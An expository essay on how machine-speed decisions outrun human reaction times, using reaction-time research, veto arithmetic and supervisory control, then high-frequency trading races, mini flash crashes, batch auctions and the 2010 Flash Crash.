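# Removal of humans from machine-speed decisions in trading, air defense and cyber operations

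## How fast people react, and what it means to be in the loop

Automated systems now make many decisions that people used to make, some of them faster than anyone could follow. Trading programs buy and sell shares in millionths of a second. Air defense batteries can identify an incoming missile and fire at it on their own, and network security software can disconnect a suspicious machine before an analyst has opened the alert. Cost and accuracy contributed to these changes, but in all three fields the time available for a decision also fell below the time a person needs to see what is happening, choose a response and act. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the US Army, argue that air defense crews can no longer do without automation, partly because threats now approach so fast.

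Whether a person can still make a difference in such a system depends partly on whether they can react in the time it allows. Human reaction times are fairly well known, because psychologists have measured them since Francis Galton's experiments in the late nineteenth century. A neural link, meaning a worn or implanted brain-computer interface that passes signals between brain and machine without using muscles, might shorten them a little. How much depends on which part of a reaction takes most of the time.

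### In, on and out of the loop

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, whether a person or a machine runs it. For example, a driver sees the car drift, decides to correct it, turns the wheel and sees the result, which starts the next round. A person *in* the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person *on* the loop watches and can stop an action, but does not have to approve it first. A person is *out of* the loop when nothing they do can affect the action in time.

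A modern car can put its driver in all three positions. When the car suggests overtaking and waits for her to tap the turn signal, she is in the loop. When it steers itself along the lane while she watches with her hands near the wheel, she is on the loop. In a crash, the airbag inflates before she could know about the collision, so she is out of the loop.

An operator may have the authority, training and duty to press a stop button and still be out of the loop, because the action is over before they can press it.

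The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a finer scale of ten levels of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, so the operator is in the loop. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, so the operator is on the loop. At level 10 the computer acts and ignores the operator. Levels 7 to 9 fit these terms less well, because the computer acts first and then informs the person always, only on request, or only if its program calls for it. Whether that person is out of the loop depends on whether anyone can still undo the action, which is possible when an administrator can restore a blocked network connection but not when an interceptor has already hit.

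### The parts of a reaction

To react, a person has to perceive a signal, decide what to do about it and move. Tests of simple reaction time involve almost no decision, because there is only one signal and one possible response. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 ms after correction for monitor and mouse delays. A separate finger-tapping test measured how long each person took to press the button, which was about 100 ms on average. Subtracting this from the uncorrected 231 ms left 131 ms for detecting the bull's-eye.

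Other large studies have found reaction times from 233 to nearly 400 ms. Some of that spread may come from the equipment, which can add as much as 100 ms to a measurement. Reaction time also depends on the limb used. *Neural Bases of Age-Related Sensorimotor Slowing in the Upper and Lower Limbs* reports that younger adults reacted in 222 ms by hand and 257 ms by foot. A car at 100 kilometers an hour travels about a meter in the extra 35 ms.

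Most decisions worth vetoing require a person to do more than notice that something has appeared. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), nearly the same volunteers watched letters flash up and pressed one button for the target, a blue P, and another for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. Their average time on this test of choice reaction rose to 550 ms. Subtracting the simple reaction time leaves 319 ms for identifying the letter and choosing the button, which is more than perception and movement took together. People needed about 47 ms longer to reject a letter that shared the target's color or shape than one that shared neither. They pressed the wrong button 6.5 percent of the time. The oldest group, aged 59 to 65, was about 120 ms slower than the youngest. Detection hardly changed with age, and nearly all of the difference was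 in deciding and moving.

The number of alternatives has a regular effect of its own. Hick's law, after the British psychologist William Edmund Hick, who published it in 1952, relates reaction time to the logarithm of the number of choices. In its common form, for equally likely choices, it reads

RT = a + b × log₂(n)

where RT is the reaction time, n is the number of choices, a covers perceiving and moving, and b is the extra time for each doubling of the choices. Take a = 200 ms and b = 150 ms, round figures for illustration only. Two choices then take 350 ms, four take 500 ms and eight take 650 ms. An operator who can only stop a machine or let it run has two choices, and on these figures will answer 300 ms sooner than a colleague who must pick one of eight remedies. (The 319 ms from the letter task is not a value for b. The volunteers also had to combine color and shape to recognize the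 letter, and that takes time however few the buttons.)

Recognition can be much faster than the letter task suggests. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 ms each and asked whether they contained an animal. Timing a hand response would have included the time taken to move, so they used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Recordings for photographs that called for a response began to differ from the rest about 150 ms after the photograph appeared, so by then the brain had done the visual work needed to answer.

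Hand responses come much later. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reports that in tests of this kind, correct hand responses begin to outnumber wrong ones at about 260 ms. When people answer by moving their eyes toward the correct picture, the figure is 120 ms. Both numbers describe the fastest reliable responses, so the average response is slower.

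Practice does not seem to shorten the 150 ms. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they processed new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. Finer distinctions do take longer. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, found that people needed another 40 to 65 ms to decide that an animal was a bird or a dog, and that this delay depended on having other animals to rule out. An operator who must tell one type of aircraft from another presumably faces the same kind of delay.

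### Stopping something that has already started

A veto often has to stop an action already in progress. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the stop-signal task, although participants in it stop their own movement rather than a machine's. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version. Participants press a left or right key according to the direction of an arrow. On about a quarter of the trials, two crosses replace the arrow after a short delay, and the participant must not press either key.

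When a person successfully stops, there is no movement to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping took. They treat each trial as a race between a go process, which the arrow starts, and a stop process, which the crosses start. Whichever finishes first determines whether the hand moves. The computer lengthens the delay between the arrow and the crosses after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, until the person stops about half the time. At that point the two processes finish at about the same time, so subtracting the delay from the person's usual reaction time to the arrow gives the stopping time.

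In the first experiment of *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (Jana, Hannah and colleagues, 2020), ten people took 470 ms to respond on ordinary trials, and the delay before the stop signal averaged 237 ms. Subtracting the delay from the response time gives a stopping time of about 233 ms. The paper's estimate, which also accounts for how often each person failed to stop, is 216 ms. Healthy adults typically take between 200 and 250 ms.

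Jana and colleagues then timed the steps involved in stopping a movement. About 120 ms after the stop signal, activity surged over the right frontal part of the brain. General suppression of the motor system began at 140 ms, and muscle activity began to fall at about 160 ms. The stopping time estimated from key presses was about 220 ms. In roughly half of the successful stops, the finger muscle had already begun to contract, but too weakly to press the key. The team explains the last 60 ms by proposing that a movement has a point of no return, after which the contraction continues to its end whatever the brain has decided. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* supports this order of events, as muscle activity in that study also ended before the behavioral stopping time.

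All of these figures come from people who had practiced or received instructions, and who expected a signal. The New Zealand volunteers had 20 practice trials and then saw a bull's-eye every 1 to 1.8 seconds in a quiet room. Even so, they slowed by 9 ms over the four-minute test. Before the letter task they had to reach 80 percent correct in practice. Thorpe's participants knew what question they had to answer, although they had not seen the photographs before. Participants in stop-signal experiments know that stop signals will come, and the standard advice to researchers is to make those signals easy to notice. Despite this, Jana and colleagues estimate that the stopping process never started on 4 percent of stop trials. Nobody in these experiments sat through a quiet night shift before the first signal came, so the laboratory values are best read as a lower limit for someone who did.

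### When a veto arrives in time

A veto is a human signal that stops or reverses an action a machine has chosen. The time window is the time from the first visible sign that the action is wrong to the moment when nobody can undo it. A veto works only if

perception + decision + movement + transmission < time window

The left side is the latency of the veto, meaning the delay between an event and the response to it. Transmission covers all the delay after the hand has moved: the button's electronics, the network and the time the machine needs to halt.

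Suppose a machine sorts parcels on a moving belt. When a parcel is 1.2 meters from the gate, a screen shows the chute the machine has picked, and a worker can press a button to hold the parcel back. At 2 meters per second, the parcel reaches the gate in 600 ms. On the New Zealand averages, the worker needs 131 ms to perceive the choice, 319 ms to decide and 100 ms to move, which adds up to 550 ms. The button and the gate add 20 ms, so the veto takes 570 ms and arrives 30 ms before the parcel does. If the manager speeds the belt up to 2.5 meters per second, the parcel reaches the gate in 480 ms and the veto comes 90 ms too late.

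That calculation uses averages, but one person's choice reactions vary from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 162 ms in the study by Woods and colleagues. So at the slower belt speed, the worker would be in time for only somewhat more than half of the wrongly sorted parcels. To catch nearly all of them, the worker would need a margin of about two standard deviations, which makes the window roughly 900 ms, and the belt would have to slow to about 1.3 meters per second.

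A neural link could remove most of the movement term. If it removed the full 100 ms, the veto would take 470 ms and, on average, just fit into the 480 ms window at 2.5 meters per second. At 3 meters per second the window is 400 ms, so the veto would still be too slow. In the stopping experiments, about 100 ms pass between the burst of frontal activity and the measured stopping time, which suggests a similar upper limit on the time saved. The signal's travel from brain to hand accounts for only about 20 ms of that interval.

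The other terms are harder to shorten. Three weeks of training did not make perception faster, and a device that reads brain signals still has to wait for the brain to process the picture. The decision must also form before it can be transmitted, though a device may detect it somewhat early from brain signals that precede a movement. Transmission could even take longer, because a computer must record and classify a stretch of brain activity before it can send anything.

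Saving 100 ms therefore changes the outcome only when the time available to respond is a few tenths of a second. Many machine processes run on quite different timescales.

| Time scale | What a machine process does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | The fastest trading programs race for the same offer | Nothing |
| Hundredths of a second | An airbag inflates | A nerve signal travels from brain to hand (about 20 ms) |
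| Tenths of a second | A parcel reaches the sorting gate | Recognize an animal (150 ms), press a button (231 ms), choose between two buttons (550 ms) |
| Seconds | A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode waits for a veto (about 15 s) | Decide and press, with little time to check |
| Minutes | An intruder's software spreads through a network | Compare records, ask a colleague, disconnect a machine |

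Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan give the 15-second figure for Patriot crews in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. They judge it too short to sort out false targets or to establish by other means whether an aircraft is friendly, although a person could make more than two dozen choice reactions in a row in that time. On that timescale, reacting is a small part of the delay, and most of the time goes into finding out whether the machine is wrong.

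### Why watching is slower than acting

A job on the loop is usually called supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes only when needed. Hawley and colleagues recount that the idea came from Sheridan's thinking about long-range space flight, where radio signals take minutes or hours to arrive and controllers on the ground cannot steer in real time. He proposed dividing control between the people on the ground and the systems on board. In machine-speed systems on Earth, the delay comes from the human nervous system, but control is divided in much the same way.

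Evidence that Hawley and colleagues cite from a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment suggests that operators replaced by an automatic controller are slower to notice that something is wrong and take longer to step in. Hick's law would predict a quick response, since a supervisor has a single button and two choices. The reasons for the delay are clearer than its size. Hawley and colleagues give no figure for it, so it cannot simply be added to the sum above as a fifth term.

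Even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers sometimes ask operators to keep a log to stay alert, but people can fill in a log without taking in what they write.

Supervisors also take longer to decide because, when an alarm sounds, they must first work out what the process is doing. Someone steering by hand already knows, having seen the effect of each correction. Dividing attention among many machines makes the supervisor's task harder. In a simulation that Cummings and colleagues describe, operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight performed markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, even though they gave only high-level instructions.

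Automation can also leave people less time to react by hiding the early signs of a fault. An automatic controller that keeps compensating for a fault holds the readings steady, so the problem becomes visible late, sometimes too late for anyone to correct it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work Hawley and colleagues draw on, wanted automatic systems to signal unambiguously when they were drifting toward failure.

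Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can keep an operator from sending a veto at all. People who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to sources that disagree with them, and a good record makes this worse. One experiment that Hawley and colleagues cite found that the more reliable the automation was, the more harm it did when it failed. When a system fails often, however, operators lose trust in it and regain that trust only slowly. The primer therefore recommends training that gives operators an accurate idea of when the machine is likely to be wrong.

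Another remedy is to hand the work back to people periodically. Cummings and colleagues mention switching the automation off for a set period every hour, and some experiments with automation that adjusts to the situation have found that performance improved and operators better understood what was going on. This requires a task that people can still do by hand at the necessary speed, so a crew could practice tracking aircraft this way but traders could not practice trading in microseconds.

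## Share trading: the race from seconds to microseconds

In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at dealing desks still acted as intermediaries in most financial transactions. Many were market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell the same share throughout the day. A market maker might bid 999 pence for a share and ask 1,001 pence. The gap between the two prices is called the spread, and it is how market makers earn their money. Investors who want to trade at once pay a penny more than the middle price or receive a penny less.

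Electronic exchanges let programs do this work. The exchange's computer keeps a list of standing offers, the order book, and matches each new order against it. A program can follow that list and the prices of hundreds of related shares, and revise its own offers after every change, while a dealer has to read the prices and type. The program can therefore quote a narrower spread at less risk, which attracts investors because they trade with whoever offers the best price. The New York Stock Exchange began to publish its quotes automatically in 2003. A study that Golub, Keane and Poon discuss in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) found that algorithmic trading then narrowed spreads, especially for large companies.

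The exchange kept manual trading as a fallback. When a share's price moved too far, generally by 1 to 5 percent, automatic trading in that share stopped while the market maker looked for more buyers or sellers. The pause lasted anywhere from a fraction of a second to a minute or two.

By 2019, algorithms traded 92 percent of US share volume, according to figures cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). People traded the other 8 percent, nearly all of it through computers. High-frequency trading is automated trading whose profit depends on reacting within milliseconds or microseconds. It made up between 26 and 61 percent of US volume from 2006 to 2018, depending on the year and the definition.

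### Why a stale quote loses money

Suppose the market maker is offering 1,000 shares at 1,001 pence when a contract on the whole stock market jumps in price in Chicago. Anyone who follows that contract can work out that the share is now worth about 1,003 pence, so the offer at 1,001 is out of date, or stale. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while other traders who have seen the same jump try to buy at 1,001 before the offer disappears.

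The exchange's computer processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The market maker loses nothing if the cancellation arrives first, but if a buyer's order does, it sells 1,000 shares for 2 pence less than they are worth and loses £20. It earns a penny a share on ordinary business, so it needs 2,000 shares of that business to recover the loss.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. The winner's whole profit comes from reacting first to public information.

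Matching the speed of the other traders helps only a little. If six equally fast firms see the jump and one of them made the stale offer, that firm's cancellation arrives first one time in six, so it still loses about £17 on average. Each firm can improve its odds by becoming slightly faster than the others. A person would lose the full £20 every time, because a faster trader needs only a few milliseconds to accept the stale offer.

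The same thing can happen to a pension fund that leaves an offer in the order book while its manager is in a meeting, so even patient investors have a reason to let a program manage their orders.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compares a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund whose shares trade in New York. Both follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their prices move together over a minute, but over a few milliseconds one moves before the other, so a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. From 2005 to 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 ms to 7 ms, while the profit from each one hardly changed. The paper estimates that this one type of trade is worth about $75 million a year.

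Competition shortened the time available to make a profit, rather than reducing the profit itself as it usually does, so every firm had to keep spending on speed to hold its place. People were already too slow to compete before most of that spending took place, since even the 97 ms available in 2005 is less than a person needs just to detect a signal.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data do not show how common such races are, because an order book records only the messages that change it and so omits traders who try to buy a stale quote but arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the legal powers of the UK's financial regulator to get a fuller record from the London Stock Exchange. Its roughly 2.2 billion messages include every failed attempt to trade or cancel, for 350 large British companies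 over 43 trading days in 2015. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network stamped each message on arrival, so the times reflect the traders' speed and exclude delays inside the exchange.

The team counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same quote at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. These margins are so small that random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order in about 4 percent of races, and the message that had arrived slightly later won.

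Races made up 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, or 44 percent if messages up to 3 ms apart count as a race. An average race was worth about £2, and a fifth of them showed a loss one second later. Spread over all trading outside the races, the winners' profits come to about half a basis point, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Market makers recover that money through wider spreads, and the team calculates that the cost of trading would fall by 17 percent if the races disappeared.

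Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total for share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolated that figure from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London counts.

Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They took about 80 percent of the shares traded in races but had supplied only 42 percent of the offers, so most of the stale quotes belonged to slower participants. The paper's theoretical appendix offers an explanation of how slow market makers can stay in business despite these losses. A fast firm that posts a quote loses most of the races for it and also gives up its chance to pick off someone else's. Together, these costs equal what a slow firm loses by being picked off every time. A slow firm therefore breaks even at the spread where quoting and picking off are equally profitable for a fast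 firm.

So a slow program can survive as a market maker. A human dealer who breaks even before drawing a salary probably can't.

### Price jumps too short for anyone to join

Faster trading also raised the worry that programs might move prices violently before anyone noticed. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012), a preprint that preceded a 2013 journal article, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 and found 18,520 sudden jumps. It defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8 percent in less than 1,500 ms, with the price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up. A spike was a rise that met the same conditions in reverse. Jumps lasting 100 to 200 ms were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000 ms.

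The argument about people is based on the sizes of the jumps. The sizes of jumps that lasted more than a second followed a power law, in which an event twice as large is always rarer by the same factor. Price movements over hours and days also follow power laws. As the team included shorter and shorter jumps, the pattern broke down at about 650 ms for crashes and 950 ms for spikes.

Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 ms to realize that her king is in checkmate. They suggest that people can still influence prices over longer periods than this, but that only machines can over shorter ones. In their account, the figure is lower for crashes because most traders own shares and react to a fall as a threat. The match with chess is only suggestive, because nobody timed a trader, and someone deciding whether a falling price is an error or bad news would probably need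 much longer than a grandmaster looking at a familiar position.

The proposed mechanism comes from a model in which N traders watch the last m price movements, each recorded only as up or down, and follow whichever of their own strategies has done best recently. There are 2^(m+1) different strategies. If m is 3, there are 16, and 100 traders crowd onto them, about six to each, so they buy or sell together and the price jumps. If m is 7, there are 256, and traders rarely share one. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings four times as large in the crowded market, where they grow in proportion to N, but only about twice as large in the uncrowded one, where they grow roughly with the square root of N.

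Johnson and colleagues equate the crowded market with an "all-machine phase", reasoning that a program that must act in milliseconds has time only for simple strategies with short memories. Their model shows that crowding could cause sudden jumps, but the link to machines is an assumption, because only the number of strategies distinguishes a person from a program in the model. Their proposed remedies are also automatic, such as adding programs whose strategies run against the popular ones.

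Golub and colleagues used the same definition of a jump and attributed the jumps to the rules that govern how orders are routed. US shares trade on many exchanges at once, and federal rules require traders to respect the best price available on any of them. The rules protect only the best quote on each exchange, not the offers behind it.

Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50. A's next buyer is at $49.50, while B has buyers for 5,000 shares at $49.99. A trader with 5,000 shares to sell can send A an *intermarket sweep order*, which tells the exchange to trade immediately without checking prices on other exchanges. The trader must also send B an order to sell 100 shares at $50, but may sell the rest on A, first at $50 and then at $49.50 and below, even though buyers on B would have paid $49.99. The price on A then drops 1 percent within milliseconds.

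On October 7, 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 percent on the New York Stock Exchange in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. All but the first of the 58 trades were marked as sweep orders. Over the four volatile months that Golub and colleagues examined, sweep orders started 68 percent of these sudden price moves. Another 5 percent began when an exchange passed part of an ordinary order to its competitors and filled the rest itself. The remaining 27.5 percent fit neither description.

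Johnson and colleagues had argued that a faulty rule about crashes could not be the cause, since spikes were just as common. That argument does not rule out sweep orders, which work the same way for buying and selling. The sweep-order mark does not identify the sender. Golub and colleagues suspect high-frequency firms, because ordinary investors cannot send such orders, but they call this speculation.

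A group of physicists in Duisburg wrote the two later studies. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* that many small orders within milliseconds must come from programs, while one very large order could come from anyone. They found that in almost 60 percent of jumps a single order had moved the price by at least 0.5 percent, and in more than 40 percent a single order had moved it past the 0.8 percent threshold.

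Henrichs and colleagues repeated the analysis on later years with much finer time stamps, and again found that a single change in the quotes often accounted for much of the jump. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a jump, which suggests that traders had withdrawn their offers and the next order traded far from the previous price. About a third of the jumps in 2021 happened on one day, January 28, and most of those were in the shares of American Airlines, as buyers fought traders who had bet on lower prices.

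| Study | Period | Jumps found | Precision of time stamps | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 2006–2011 | 18,520 | Milliseconds | Programs crowd into the same strategies |
| Golub and colleagues | Sept.–Nov. 2008, May 2010 | 5,140 | 25 ms | Sweep orders and routing rules |
| Braun and colleagues | 2007–2008 | 5,529 | 1 second | Single large orders |
| Henrichs and colleagues | 2014 and 2021 | 526 and 1,461 | Milliseconds, then nanoseconds | Gaps in the order book |

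The later studies suggest that a distinct all-machine phase is not needed to explain the price jumps. Large orders and thin order books account for many of them, and the pattern changed little from 2007 to 2021, while machines took over most of the remaining trading. Crowding among programs could still explain many of the jumps that had no dominant order. None of the four data sets identifies who sent which orders, so they cannot show how often a person was responsible.

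The price jumps in Golub and colleagues' sample lasted 413 ms on average, less time than a person needs to choose between two buttons, so the cause hardly matters to someone trying to stop one. (The definition excludes jumps longer than 1.5 seconds, so it selects events that people are too slow to stop.) The cause matters more for prevention. A person who typed a very large order could have split it up, and a sweep order always carries a limit price, the worst price the sender will accept. A tighter limit would have ended some of these jumps early without anyone having to react.

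### Taking away the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to stop processing orders one at a time and hold *frequent batch auctions* instead. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price, so arriving first within the interval would bring no advantage.

In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to withdraw the stale offer at 1,001 pence. If it didn't, traders competing for the 1,000 shares would bid the price up towards 1,003, and the market maker would keep most of the £20. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would gain only when news broke in a brief window before the end of an interval, which makes up a ten-thousandth of the time. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that batching should leave more shares on offer at each price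 and so make sudden price jumps less likely.

At a tenth of a second, the auctions would end the race between machines without returning anyone to the loop.

From 2014, the Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in five-second auctions, slow enough for a person to make about nine choice reactions in a row. It was the only major market to use auctions throughout the day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. On March 23, 2020, it switched to continuous trading, keeping auctions for the open and close. The exchange explained that other major markets traded continuously and that it expected the change to improve efficiency and transparency.

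The results are in dispute. Citadel Securities, a market maker with a commercial interest in the answer, reports in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that the number of shares on offer more than doubled after the switch and that spreads narrowed. Academic economists who measured the change against a control group found instead that market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders and displayed fewer shares, and that investors paid more to trade.

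Both results are harder to trust because the switch came during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, on a day when Taiwan's main index fell 3.7 percent. A control group makes the academic result somewhat more reliable, but it corrects for the turmoil only to the extent that the pandemic affected both groups alike. Taiwan also isn't a direct test of the proposal by Budish and colleagues, since its auctions were fifty times as long as the interval they suggest.

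*Speed bumps* are a smaller change. The exchange holds incoming orders for a fixed, very short time before processing them. If it delayed every message equally, the fastest trader would still be first, so some actions have to be exempt. Some designs let market makers cancel orders without waiting. IEX, a US exchange, holds orders for 350 microseconds and can reprice certain standing orders itself during that time. The delay is at least 35 times the usual winning margin in London, and less than a thousandth of a person's choice reaction time. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed bump proposals from 2015 to 2019, including one from the London Metal Exchange, and note that regulators had not broadly agreed on whether to intervene.

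### What people still decide

Henrichs and colleagues describe the resulting market as almost pure machine trading. The remaining human decisions come before or after the moment of trading. Fund managers choose which shares to hold and how quickly to buy them. People on trading desks choose the program that will carry out an order and set its limits. They can also switch it off if something looks wrong, though by then it may have made thousands of trades.

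Exchanges and regulators take much longer to make decisions. Taiwan took about ten years to move from auctions to continuous trading, which cut the time a person had to respond to a price from five seconds to effectively none.

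## The 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital's 45 minutes

During the Flash Crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. On the morning of August 1, 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered, costing the firm more than $460 million.

Both events lasted long enough for people to notice and respond. In the Flash Crash, an automatic pause halted the steepest fall before anyone could have worked out the cause. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, and one of their attempted fixes made the problem worse.

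### A large sale on a nervous afternoon

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The E-mini's price usually reflects changes in the value of US shares as a whole before share prices do.

The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulators of futures and share trading, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of it. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5 percent. Standing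 offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. It chose to use a program rather than ask a broker to find buyers or have its own traders enter the orders by hand. The program aimed to make its sales equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how little time the sale took. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

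Tying sales to volume can make a program sell faster even when there are no new buyers. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 4,500 in the next. If the buyers then trade contracts back and forth among themselves, volume might rise to 100,000 without any new buyers, and the program would sell 9,000.

On May 6, high-frequency traders bought many of the first E-mini contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell by about 3 percent. Other firms were buying E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

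In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those seconds, and standing offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

The last part of the fall was even faster. CME's chief executive told regulators that the E-mini lost 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds, including the last 6 points in 5 milliseconds (Donohue 2010, *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*). The final sales came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

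### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 a CME safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the exchange's computer stops matching orders if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points. Traders can still submit, change and cancel orders during the halt. The computer then restarts the market with the same kind of auction that opens each trading day.

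The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 points, slightly above its low of 1,056, and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and made more than half of its sales afterward, while the price was rising and enough buyers had returned to absorb them.

In five seconds, a trader who is already watching the screen can cancel an order or enter a simple one, but cannot find out why the market has fallen. In the same time, a program could recalculate prices, compare them with other markets and revise its orders many times.

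The pause also let offers to buy accumulate. During continuous trading, an offer disappears as soon as a seller accepts it, so buyers who arrive one at a time during a rush of selling hardly slow the fall in prices. After the pause, the auction matched the accumulated offers with the sellers' orders all at once. In effect, CME held one of the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues want exchanges to hold all day.

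Donohue credited the pause with helping the recovery. He pointed out that the stock exchanges had no equivalent safeguard and that some individual shares kept falling for minutes after the E-mini began to recover. CME had an interest in that conclusion, and individual shares may have fallen for longer partly because they are harder to trade in quantity than an index contract. Still, the fall stopped so abruptly at the pause that coincidence is unlikely.

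The market remained fragile afterwards. According to CFTC staff figures reported by the futures trade association FIA, spreads soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. People would then need time to read and judge the news, and a program's fresh price calculation cannot replace that judgment.

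### When programs handed control back to people

The second part of the crash happened in individual shares. At about 2:45, many firms' trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits. The firms had designed these pauses to let traders and risk managers assess the market before trading resumed, so people who had been supervising the programs (on the loop) suddenly had to decide whether to resume trading (in the loop).

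Traders had to consider whether a price was a data error and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving a firm with shares it thought it had sold. Because so many kinds of securities were falling together, some traders feared a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of the stocks they usually traded. Others offered to trade fewer shares or withdrew from the market completely.

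Any one firm had good reason to stop trading and think. But when many stopped at once, they withdrew their offers to buy while other people's sell orders kept arriving. CME's pause, by contrast, had stopped both buyers and sellers.

Market makers had to keep a quote in place even when they did not want to trade, so they posted *stub quotes* at prices they never expected anyone to accept. During the crash, some orders had nothing else to trade against. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54. The New York Stock Exchange had switched Accenture to its slower, partly manual mode more than a minute and a half earlier, but sell orders could go to other exchanges that were still trading at full speed.

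Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. That evening the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel them all. People could still undo these trades hours after the machines had acted because a trade, unlike a missile launch, can be reversed in the accounts.

However, the possibility of reversal made some traders less willing to buy during the crash, because they did not know which trades the exchanges would cancel. Anyone who bought a share at a very low price and sold another to balance the risk could be left with only the sale if the purchase was canceled. The SEC and the exchanges later agreed on clearer rules for canceling trades.

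### Disputes over the cause

The regulators traced the start of the crash to the mutual fund's selling program. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected that the fund accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that its 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume.

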